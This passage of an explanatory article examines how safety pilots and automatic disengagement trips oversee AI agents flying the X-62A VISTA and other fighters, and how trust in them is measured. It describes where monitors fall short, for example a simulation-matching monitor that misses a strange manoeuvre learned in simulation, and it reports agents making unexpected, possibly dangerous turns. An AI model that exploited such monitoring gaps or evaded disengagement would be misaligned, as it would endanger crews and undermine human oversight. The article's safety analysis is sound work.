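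A fighter pilot would recognize most of the manoeuvres, but at times an agent evaded the missile in an unfamiliar way. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled an agent turning left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which made the crew float in their seats. Pushing reverses the lift, so when the aircraft is banked right, the lift points down and to the left.

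The aircraft also descends quickly. At 60 degrees of bank and −1 g, gravity and half of the reversed lift both pull it down, so it accelerates downwards at 1.5 g. Starting from level flight, it would lose about 220 feet in three seconds. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from the flight. The VISTA's lower limit in 2001 was −2.44 g, so an agent could fly a manoeuvre like this without setting off a load-factor trip.

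Over an empty range, the surprise did little harm, though Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating". It could be dangerous in a head-on pass, where the other pilot would see the wings roll right and expect a right turn. The safety pilot might make the same mistake and wait too long to intervene.

The Have Remy tests also included a different kind of monitor, which Lockheed Martin describes as algorithms that assess how well an agent's performance in the real aircraft matches its performance in simulation. In principle, such a monitor could detect abnormal behavior even while speed, load and angle of attack were normal. But if an agent had already learned the strange left turn in simulation, the turn in flight would match the simulation and the crew would get no warning. Lockheed Martin hasn't published how well the algorithms worked or whether they could disconnect an agent.

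### HAVE HEAT: finding the other aircraft

The threat in Have Remy was simulated, but in HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, the X-62A intercepted a real T-38 jet trainer with a pilot on board (AIN, 2026). The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights using the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor carried under the aircraft. A photograph in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) shows a crew of two leaving for one of the flights.

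The agent's task was to reach what Lockheed Martin calls a "tactical intercept position". The company doesn't give that position's distance from the T-38, the closing speeds or the number of times the crew took over. The 27 successful intercepts are good evidence that an agent can steer by a real sensor, but without these figures they don't show how safely it flies near another aircraft.

In the 2023 dogfights, the X-62A and the crewed F-16 exchanged data directly the whole time, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received everything it needed to know about its adversary from the adversary itself, perhaps as fewer than 100 numbers. This was much easier to use than data from a sensor, which can produce megabits every second that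 software has to turn into an estimate of where the other aircraft is.

An infrared sensor detects heat and sends out no signal of its own. It measures direction well, but it doesn't directly measure distance. Software can estimate the distance, for example from how the direction changes as its own aircraft manoeuvres. Errors in that estimate have a large effect on the predicted gap between the aircraft. If both aircraft fly straight and are still far apart compared with the gap, then:

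m = ωr² / v

Here m is the distance by which they will miss, ω is the rate at which the direction to the other aircraft is changing (in radians per second), r is the distance to it and v is the closing speed.

Suppose two fighters are 10,000 feet apart, closing at 900 knots, and will miss by 500 feet. The direction from one to the other changes by a little over 0.4 degrees per second. If the software wrongly puts the other aircraft at 14,000 feet away, it will predict a miss of 980 feet and a pass almost three seconds too late, even if it measures the direction perfectly and knows the closing speed. Published accounts of HAVE HEAT don't give the errors in the system's distance estimates or explain how it made them.

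The sensor can also lose its target. Search notes that infrared sensors may drop out when the target contrasts too little with the sky. If the sensor is in a pod under the fuselage, the aircraft itself may block its view during a hard turn. A pilot can sometimes find the opponent again by looking over a shoulder, but the agent has only its last estimate until the sensor recovers. The engineers must decide how long the agent may keep flying on that estimate.

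An agent that uses an onboard sensor doesn't rely on the other aircraft to report its position correctly. In a test, the crew could also compare the two sources. The T-38 could keep sending its position to the X-62A's crew and to a separate safety monitor, while the agent used only the infrared data. The crew could then disconnect the agent if its estimate drifted, even before its flying looked wrong. Whether the HAVE HEAT team did this is not public.

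### HAVE HOLIDAYS and the X-62A's upgrade

In the same month, the Test Pilot School ran a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, to try new software and hardware on the X-62A's mission computer. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the programme included a third-party agent, one not developed by the main contractor, but doesn't name the developer. Several companies' agents had flown on the aircraft in 2022, so the new step was probably getting an outside agent to work with the upgraded computer.

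The programme also tested "enhanced safety rules" to prevent an autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits that its users set. The Air Force hasn't published the rules. If they can stop an agent from crossing a limit, they are more like the Guardrails filter than like training rules that an agent learns to follow. They could be especially useful for enforcing the test team's own limits on a third-party agent.

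The X-62A is partway through a larger upgrade funded by the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The next phase will add a PhantomStrike radar, more computing power and modern data links. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that researchers will then be able to study sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors.

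The radar should help with infrared's weakness in judging distance, because it can measure distance directly. Combining the two sensors can also reveal a fault. If the radar puts another aircraft 10,000 feet away and the infrared estimate is 14,000, the software can detect that at least one is wrong, but it still needs a rule for how to respond. Averaging the two would give 12,000 feet, which is wrong if either sensor was right, so a cautious safety monitor would use the shorter distance.

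### An AI agent on the Gripen E

Sweden had tested an agent on a fighter with working sensors almost a year before HAVE HEAT. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, had controlled its Gripen E on three flights, the first on May 28, 2025. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) dates the third to June 3. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur learned partly through self-play, practising against versions of itself.

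All three flights practised combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, but the pilot made the decision to shoot. The opponent was a crewed Gripen D, according to *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025).

The Gripen used sensor data to track its target. Saab also varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and at times switched off the command-and-control data that a fighter normally receives from outside. These tests were useful for checking whether Centaur depended too much on one kind of setup. They are weaker evidence about collisions, because opponents fighting from beyond visual range do not need to come close to each other. The Gripen E has one seat, so its safety pilot worked alone, like the VENOM pilot, but had far more time to react than in a dogfight.

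### Uncrewed aircraft beside crewed fighters

The American programmes are meant to lead to uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes production contracts for two types, the FQ-42 and FQ-44, and a plan to buy over 150 such aircraft by the end of the decade. The Air Force calls them "semi-autonomous", and a person elsewhere supervises them because they have no safety pilot on board.

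The person controlling an uncrewed aircraft may be flying a fighter at the same time. In a 2025 training exercise, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. The US Navy demonstrated crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together on December 11, 2025, according to NAVAIR (2026). TWZ reports that F-22 pilots will be the first airborne controllers for the Air Force's new aircraft and that humans will continue to authorize lethal attacks.

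According to the official account of the Valkyrie exercise, operators keep "strategic and ethical oversight". This covers decisions such as where the aircraft should go and whether it may attack. A safety pilot on the X-62A can feel the aircraft move, look outside and take the controls within seconds. A supervisor in another cockpit has to notice a problem from a distance and send a command over a data link, which may be slow or fail.

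If nobody is on board to take over when the agent is disconnected, other software has to fly the aircraft, at least until a remote operator can. It might level the wings and climb, or fly to a safe waiting area, but the designers have to choose a response that is also safe for the fighters nearby. A sudden climb could be the wrong choice if the lead aircraft is above.

The Air Force's training rules require 1,000 feet between a crewed aircraft and a remotely piloted one that its crew can see and talk to. If a fighter and an uncrewed aircraft are flying side by side at that distance and the uncrewed aircraft wrongly turns towards the fighter at 5 g, it would cover the 1,000 feet in about 3.5 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to roll. If the supervisor needs two seconds to react and the data link and aircraft need another second to respond, only about half a second is left to turn away. Either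 the fighter's pilot has to dodge or the uncrewed aircraft needs automatic protection that doesn't wait for a command.

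## How far safety pilots can trust automatic disengagement

While an AI agent is flying, the safety pilot relies on the agent, the system that disconnects it, and the pilot's own ability to recover the aircraft. Any one of these can fail while the other two work, so evidence that one works does not show that the others do. A hundred smooth dogfights would be a good sign about the agent, but if none triggered an automatic disengagement, they would not have tested the disengagement system or given the pilot practice at recovering the aircraft.

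An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose an agent needs disconnecting in one flight out of ten. The system fails to disconnect it in one such case out of 1,000, which always causes an accident. After a successful disconnection, the pilot fails to recover the aircraft one time in 100. The risk of an accident per flight is then:

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

That is about one accident in 900 flights, and failed recoveries cause nine-tenths of the accidents. Making the disconnection system ten times more reliable would only reduce the risk to about one in 1,000. At these rates, the test team should work on the agent or the pilot's recovery instead.

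Pilots can also trust a system too much or too little. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a briefing on pilots who supervise an AI in a dogfight, uses three probabilities to define these errors. P_auto is the chance that the machine succeeds at a task, P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of P_auto. Then:

over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

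under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot who acts early would prevent 95 percent of some kind of accident, while a safety trip would prevent 90 percent. A pilot who believes the trip would prevent 99 percent will wait for the trip rather than act early, so 10 percent of these accidents will happen instead of 5 percent.

P_auto depends on the danger. It may be very close to 1 when an agent is about to exceed a load limit, but it could be zero when the agent is about to hit another aircraft, because the known trips don't monitor the distance to an opponent. A pilot can therefore be right to rely on the trips in a hard turn but not at the merge a few seconds later.

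### Measuring trust in flight

DARPA began studying pilots' trust early in the ACE programme, before any AI agent flew the X-62A. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory fitted two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that measure a pilot's physiological responses. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* (2021) explains that a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions. For the pilot under study, it was as if the AI were flying. This was a sensible way to produce real g-forces and motion without connecting unproven software to the controls, but it couldn't test disengagement because a human was flying the aircraft throughout.

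The most detailed published experiment, reported by Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, involved nine pilots and nine live dogfight scenarios. Each pilot did a mission management task while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers looked for signs of trust in whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how often the pilot looked back to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. They compared the results with ordinary trust questionnaires and concluded that trust can be measured during a fight.

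Highland and colleagues didn't assess whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low, leaving that for later work. Edwards Air Force Base cited pilots never using the X-62A's safety switch in the 2023 dogfights as evidence that the tests were safe. In the experiment by Highland and colleagues, a pilot who doesn't disengage is showing trust, whether or not the agent deserves it. The absence of takeovers may reflect both safety and trust, but it alone doesn't show whether the agent behaved well or the pilot was too relaxed about a bad one.

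Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) report a smaller experiment in *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*. Six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriately an agent behaved in live dogfights, again with a human pilot carrying out its decisions. Their ratings varied with the difficulty of the adversary. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result is a reason to be careful about trust that pilots have formed in one kind of fight.

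In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted what DARPA called a "Trust Capstone", which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A later that year to calibrate pilots' trust. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* describes a thirty-day deployment of two of the L-29s to Edwards in 2024, which included a trust project called Have Fortitude.

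More recent work tries to direct the pilot's attention as well as measure it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, recorded pilots' gaze, head position, workload and performance during live combat manoeuvres, while agents appeared to control the aircraft. When a system helped pilots divide their attention, they performed better at their tasks, their workload fell and their trust rose. The rise in trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before, or if the system helped them notice when not to trust it.

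Taylor likewise notes that a well-calibrated display must sometimes reduce the user's trust in the system. Pilots in that project tried a display in virtual reality that showed the agent's assessment of its position (offensive, neutral or defensive) and an estimate of its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The display was also meant to warn of coming manoeuvres, but that feature did not fully work in time for the evaluation. Pilots found the position indicator useful, while the chance of winning was hard to compute. The manoeuvre warning would probably be the most valuable of the three for a safety pilot, because an agent with a 75 percent chance of winning can still be on course to hit its opponent.

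The L-29 subjects had a second job, much as a future fighter pilot with AI wingmen would. The findings on divided attention may apply better to the lone pilot of a VENOM F-16 than to the X-62A's safety pilot, who has a second crew member to handle the test points and can spend nearly the whole fight watching.

### How F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

Pilots have far more experience with Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, than with AI agents. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarizes a study that tracked pilots' opinions of Auto GCAS from 2015 to 2018.

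| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, "moderate at best" |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. Pilots liked the two chevrons on the display that move together as an activation approaches, because they made the system predictable. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, analysed the first-year interviews and found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism, and tended to blame its faults on hardware.

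The turning point came in the second year, when a video showed the system saving a student. By the third year the system was part of the training curriculum. Instructors had also told pilots to practise with a related function that flies a similar recovery at the pilot's request, so many knew how a recovery felt even if they had never needed one.

About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had still never experienced an activation, so their trust must have come largely from training, demonstrations and other people's stories. That was not irrational, since the saves were real, but a video of a save can persuade a pilot without showing how often the system fails. Fewer pilots answered the survey each year, and those who stopped responding may have had different opinions from those who continued.

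The study is encouraging about automatic systems in general, but the reasons for trusting Auto GCAS don't all apply to safety trips. Auto GCAS flies the whole recovery, so it can save a pilot who has passed out. A safety trip leaves most of the recovery to the safety pilot, so even when it works perfectly, the flight can end badly if the pilot is unconscious, confused or out of time.

### Attention and the speed of a takeover

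A civil test programme gives some idea of how pilots prepare to take over. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023, in which software taxied, flew and landed a two-seat light aircraft. Two test pilots and three engineers watched the recordings and rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment and how much trust they would have needed to let it continue. A pilot takes over when the trust needed exceeds the trust they have in the software.

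The pilot needed to trust the software more during take-off and most during landing. During both, the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. In cruise, where the software flew more precisely than the pilot, trust slowly grew and the hand moved away. The trust ratings are reconstructions from memory and video, and several people who wrote the paper work for the software's maker, but the pilot's hand position is easy to check on film.

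Keeping a hand on the switch at dangerous moments saves some time, but the pilot has to recognize those moments, and in a dogfight they can arrive within seconds. The way trust slowly grows in cruise also suggests how monitoring dulls attention. After many good fights, a pilot has less reason to expect a bad one and may watch less carefully. The X-62A's fights are short and busy, so boredom is probably a smaller problem there than on a long flight.

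Wang and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to danger. One pilot preferred to taxi by hand because the software was slower than a human. During tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, pilots tolerated larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. A count of takeovers therefore includes some prompted by impatience or discomfort, as well as those prompted by failures.

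Even brief lapses of attention are dangerous at high closing speed. If a pilot alternates between four seconds looking at a display and four seconds watching the other aircraft, and the agent makes a wrong turn at a random moment, there is a 50% chance that the pilot is watching and can notice at once. Otherwise the wrong turn goes unseen for an average of two seconds and at most four. This delay adds to the two seconds that the head-on calculation allowed for reacting. In a head-on pass at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft get about 7,000 feet closer in four seconds.

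Thompson (2022) investigated which parts of a fight create the most workload for the supervising pilot, including distance between the aircraft as a possible factor, in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*. If workload is highest when the aircraft are close, pilots will have the least attention to spare when they most need to judge the agent.

Recognizing a failure is also hard because an unexpected manoeuvre may be a good one. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, describes supervising the first flight of the software that will control the Air Force's new uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft had only to stay within an area at a given height and speed, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search commanded it onto a pre-planned heading to make it less likely to turn in a direction the team didn't expect and perhaps cause a collision. The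 intervention worked in a controlled test with an expert on call. In a dogfight, the safety pilot might have only a second or two to tell a clever turn from a wrong one.

These studies provide much better evidence about attention and preparation than about how long a takeover lasts. Measuring takeover time requires failures the pilot doesn't expect, which are hard to repeat. A team needs to measure 59 takeovers to be 95 percent confident that the slowest is slower than at least 95 percent of all such takeovers. Nine pilots could provide that many with about seven each, but after the first one or two they would expect the next. If the team counts only each pilot's first surprise failure, more than a quarter of all takeovers could still be slower than the slowest of the nine.

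### The case for relying on the trips, and its limits

Engineers have good reasons to rely on the VISTA's trips, which have a record going back to the 1990s and work the same way whatever software is flying. Gray, whose safety depended on them, told The Air Current that they protect the aircraft "very, very well". The low-risk ratings of the AI tests are another reason to trust the trips.

The trip limits are also stricter than the F-16's own limits. If a trip failed to fire at 6.8 g, the aircraft would usually survive, and the recorded data would show that it had exceeded the trip limit. A team that reviewed the data could then find the fault before it caused an accident.

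The aircraft may already have had enough automatic disengagements to show that they fail less than once in 1,000 times. That would take roughly 3,000 disengagements without a failure. Almost a thousand students and staff had flown on the aircraft by 2021, so an average of three disengagements per person would be about enough, but that average is a guess. Gray's comments don't include a count of disengagements or failures, and without one outsiders can't verify the system's reliability.

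That history is also weak evidence about dogfights. In handling tests, the VISTA's crews often flew near the limits on purpose, usually with no other aircraft close by. A pilot who needs a breath after a trip, as Gray described, has time for one over an empty range but perhaps not 1,000 feet from an opponent. The trip might also add to the danger, because the aircraft stops doing what the opponent expected while both crews are trying to stay apart.

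Developers train agents to stay clear of the trip limits, so as the agents improve, fewer fights end in a trip and safety pilots get less practice at recovering from one. A pilot who once met trips several times a week might go months without one. The test team can solve this by setting off trips deliberately, in safe conditions and without telling the safety pilot exactly when. This would take some flight time, but it would also produce data on the trips and the pilot's recoveries.

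The VISTA's record doesn't apply to the VENOM F-16s, which may not have automatic disengagement trips at all. Their equipment would need its own record, even if it ran the same agent.

### What a clean record can prove

If an event has a probability p on each flight, the chance of seeing none in n independent flights is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5 percent:

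p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If pilots never disengage the AI in n independent and comparable flights, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the disengagement rate is close to 3/n for large n. Defense One (2024) reports 21 ACE test flights from December 2022 to September 2023. If none of those flights had a disengagement, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent, or about one flight in eight, at that confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent would take 299 flights without a disengagement.

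The dogfights alone provide less evidence. If there were 12 flights against the crewed F-16 in 2023, a clean record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. Counting fights instead of flights would lower the limit. At ten fights per flight, 21 flights would make 210 fights, and the limit would be 1.4 percent per fight. But fights on the same flight share the same software, crew and weather, so they are not independent tests.

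The flights were also not comparable, because the team kept editing the software. If each flight effectively used a new agent, each agent had only one clean flight, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. Most edits probably changed little, so the evidence is stronger than that, but weaker than 21 clean flights by one unchanged agent. The total is now higher than 21 because AI agents have kept flying, and according to DARPA one had flown a VENOM F-16 by July 2026. The additional flights would be useful if the team recorded every takeover and trip and grouped the flights by software version.

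According to Defense One, Hefron told reporters that the purpose of the 2023 campaign was to establish a way "to demonstrate that we can safely test these AI agents". A short campaign can do that, and it would be unfair to fault this one for not also proving a low failure rate. But its clean record does not measure the agent's reliability.

The number of flights an aircraft has made is even weaker evidence about the trips, because their reliability has to be judged by how they perform when they should fire. Showing that a trip fails less than once in every 1,000 times it should fire takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. The Auto GCAS research flights included 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, which rules out only failure rates above about one in 560. That programme was unusually long and successful,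 so a team is unlikely to reach 3,000 trials of a new system through flight tests alone.

### What ground tests and simulators can add

Engineers can run many of the trials in a parked aircraft. They feed the monitor false readings, such as a load factor that climbs past its limit, and check that it disconnects the experimental controller in time. At 30 seconds per trial, 3,000 trials take 25 hours.

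The VISTA monitors over 200 limits, so 3,000 trials spread evenly would test each one about 15 times, and 15 successes for a limit are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 percent. Testing each of 200 limits 3,000 times would take 600,000 trials, or 5,000 hours. But the limits probably share much of the disengagement system, such as the final step that disconnects the controller, and every trial tests whatever they share. The team could test the shared parts thousands of times and check each sensor and threshold less often.

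Ground tests can miss problems because a parked aircraft doesn't bend under load or shake at high angle of attack, and engineers can only inject faults they have thought of. They also don't show how the aircraft settles after a successful disconnection. Test flights are still necessary, but they can concentrate on a few disengagements that check whether the ground results hold in the air.

Simulation is most useful for studying the pilot's recovery. A team could take thousands of positions and speeds from recorded dogfights and simulate an automatic disengagement at each one, with the pilot starting to recover after one, two, three or four seconds. The results would show where disengagement is safe and where it would leave too little height or separation. If a simulated recovery loses 900 feet and the same recovery in flight loses 1,000, the team can correct the simulation and rerun it.

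The team would then need to test real pilots, because a simulated pilot is never surprised. A ground simulator can safely produce sudden trips with an opponent close by, but it leaves out the sustained g-forces that make a real recovery harder. Flights in the L-29s could add those forces, with a second pilot on board to keep the aircraft safe. Together, these tests could replace the assumed two-second reaction time with a measured range.

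Simulation also has to be updated as the agent changes. Search proposes that simulators give operators a "heatmap" of how reliably an agent does different tasks, but warns that even ten thousand years of flawless training data would not protect an agent from a bug in its newest software. The quality of sensor data may also differ between training and real missions. A heatmap made for one version of the agent may be wrong for the next. A map of safe recoveries should stay accurate for longer because it depends mainly on the aircraft and the pilot.

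### General Kelly's condition

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Mark Kelly, who led Air Combat Command, insisted that fighter pilots must be fully convinced that uncrewed aircraft are trustworthy and safe to fly with before the Air Force buys them in the thousands. Otherwise, Kelly believed, pilots would resist the technology. The magazine also reported that Kelly agreed with Kendall that the technology for prototypes existed, but wanted pilots to work with early versions and help decide where to put the emphasis.

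Kelly was talking about pilots who would fly beside AI-controlled aircraft, but the argument also applies to safety pilots on board. The first year of the Auto GCAS study supports it, since some units switched off a system that could already save lives. A safety pilot who distrusts the automatic disengagement may likewise disconnect the agent too early for the test to produce useful data.

Hefron prioritised safe operation in the dogfights so that pilots could gain confidence that the AI would function as expected. Robert Winkler, a panellist in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Vectors* (2023), recommended involving operators from the beginning and building trust through "repeatable and reliable" behaviour, which pilots also demand of human wingmen. In the association's later discussion, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, a panellist cited VISTA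 and VENOM as ways for people to learn whether they can trust the software while still supervising it.

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A during a practice dogfight, and neither Kendall nor the safety pilot in the back seat touched the controls, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. Kendall's willingness to take the personal risk showed strong confidence, but one flight adds little evidence about how safe the system is. Kendall also had a policy to promote, because the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, according to Copp (2024) in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. MiGFlug's *The Drones Are Coming to Red Flag* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after leaving office, Kendall argued that trust had become the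 critical variable for these aircraft and proposed building it by sending them to Red Flag, a large Air Force combat exercise.

Search raises a difficulty for Winkler's standard. An agent that always did what its operator expected would give the Air Force little advantage over an ordinary drone, so the Air Force wants some surprises from it. Search would have operators judge an agent by the measured probability of what it will do in given conditions. That is a reasonable standard for the agent, but the disconnection system should meet Winkler's. A safety pilot may welcome an original manoeuvre from the agent but needs a safety trip to respond as expected.

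Kelly's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Pilots who aren't satisfied with a system will switch it off or take over early, whatever its failure rate, but a video and a few good flights can satisfy pilots long before anyone knows that rate. In July 2026, according to DARPA, Valpiani still said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.
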